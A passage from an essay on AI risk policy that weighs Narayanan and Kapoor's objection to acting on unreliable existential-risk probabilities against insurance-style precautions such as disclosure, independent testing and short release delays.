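They recommend public disclosure, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. Casper and colleagues list many of the same measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, also calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from the leading developers. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore agree on rules that would help them find out how large it is, though they remain divided over costly restrictions on what companies may build or release.

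Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a policy only for reasons the public can examine, especially when it burdens some people much more than others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object in particular to multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development, so the whole decision depends on a number nobody can justify. They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

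The first half of that test resembles robust decision making, but the second half is much stricter because it rules out insurance. A household that buys fire insurance expects to lose money if the risk of fire is negligible, and buys it because the risk might not be. Narayanan and Kapoor are less demanding about lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, so they needn't object to a support programme for office workers. But for catastrophes, where insurance matters most, their test would allow only precautions whose other benefits justify them.

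One reader of their essay made a related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader wanted policies that also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, which is a reasonable rule for a permanent ban. The rule is less convincing for a short delay in releasing one model while independent testers examine it, if the delay ends on a fixed date unless the government publishes evidence for extending it.
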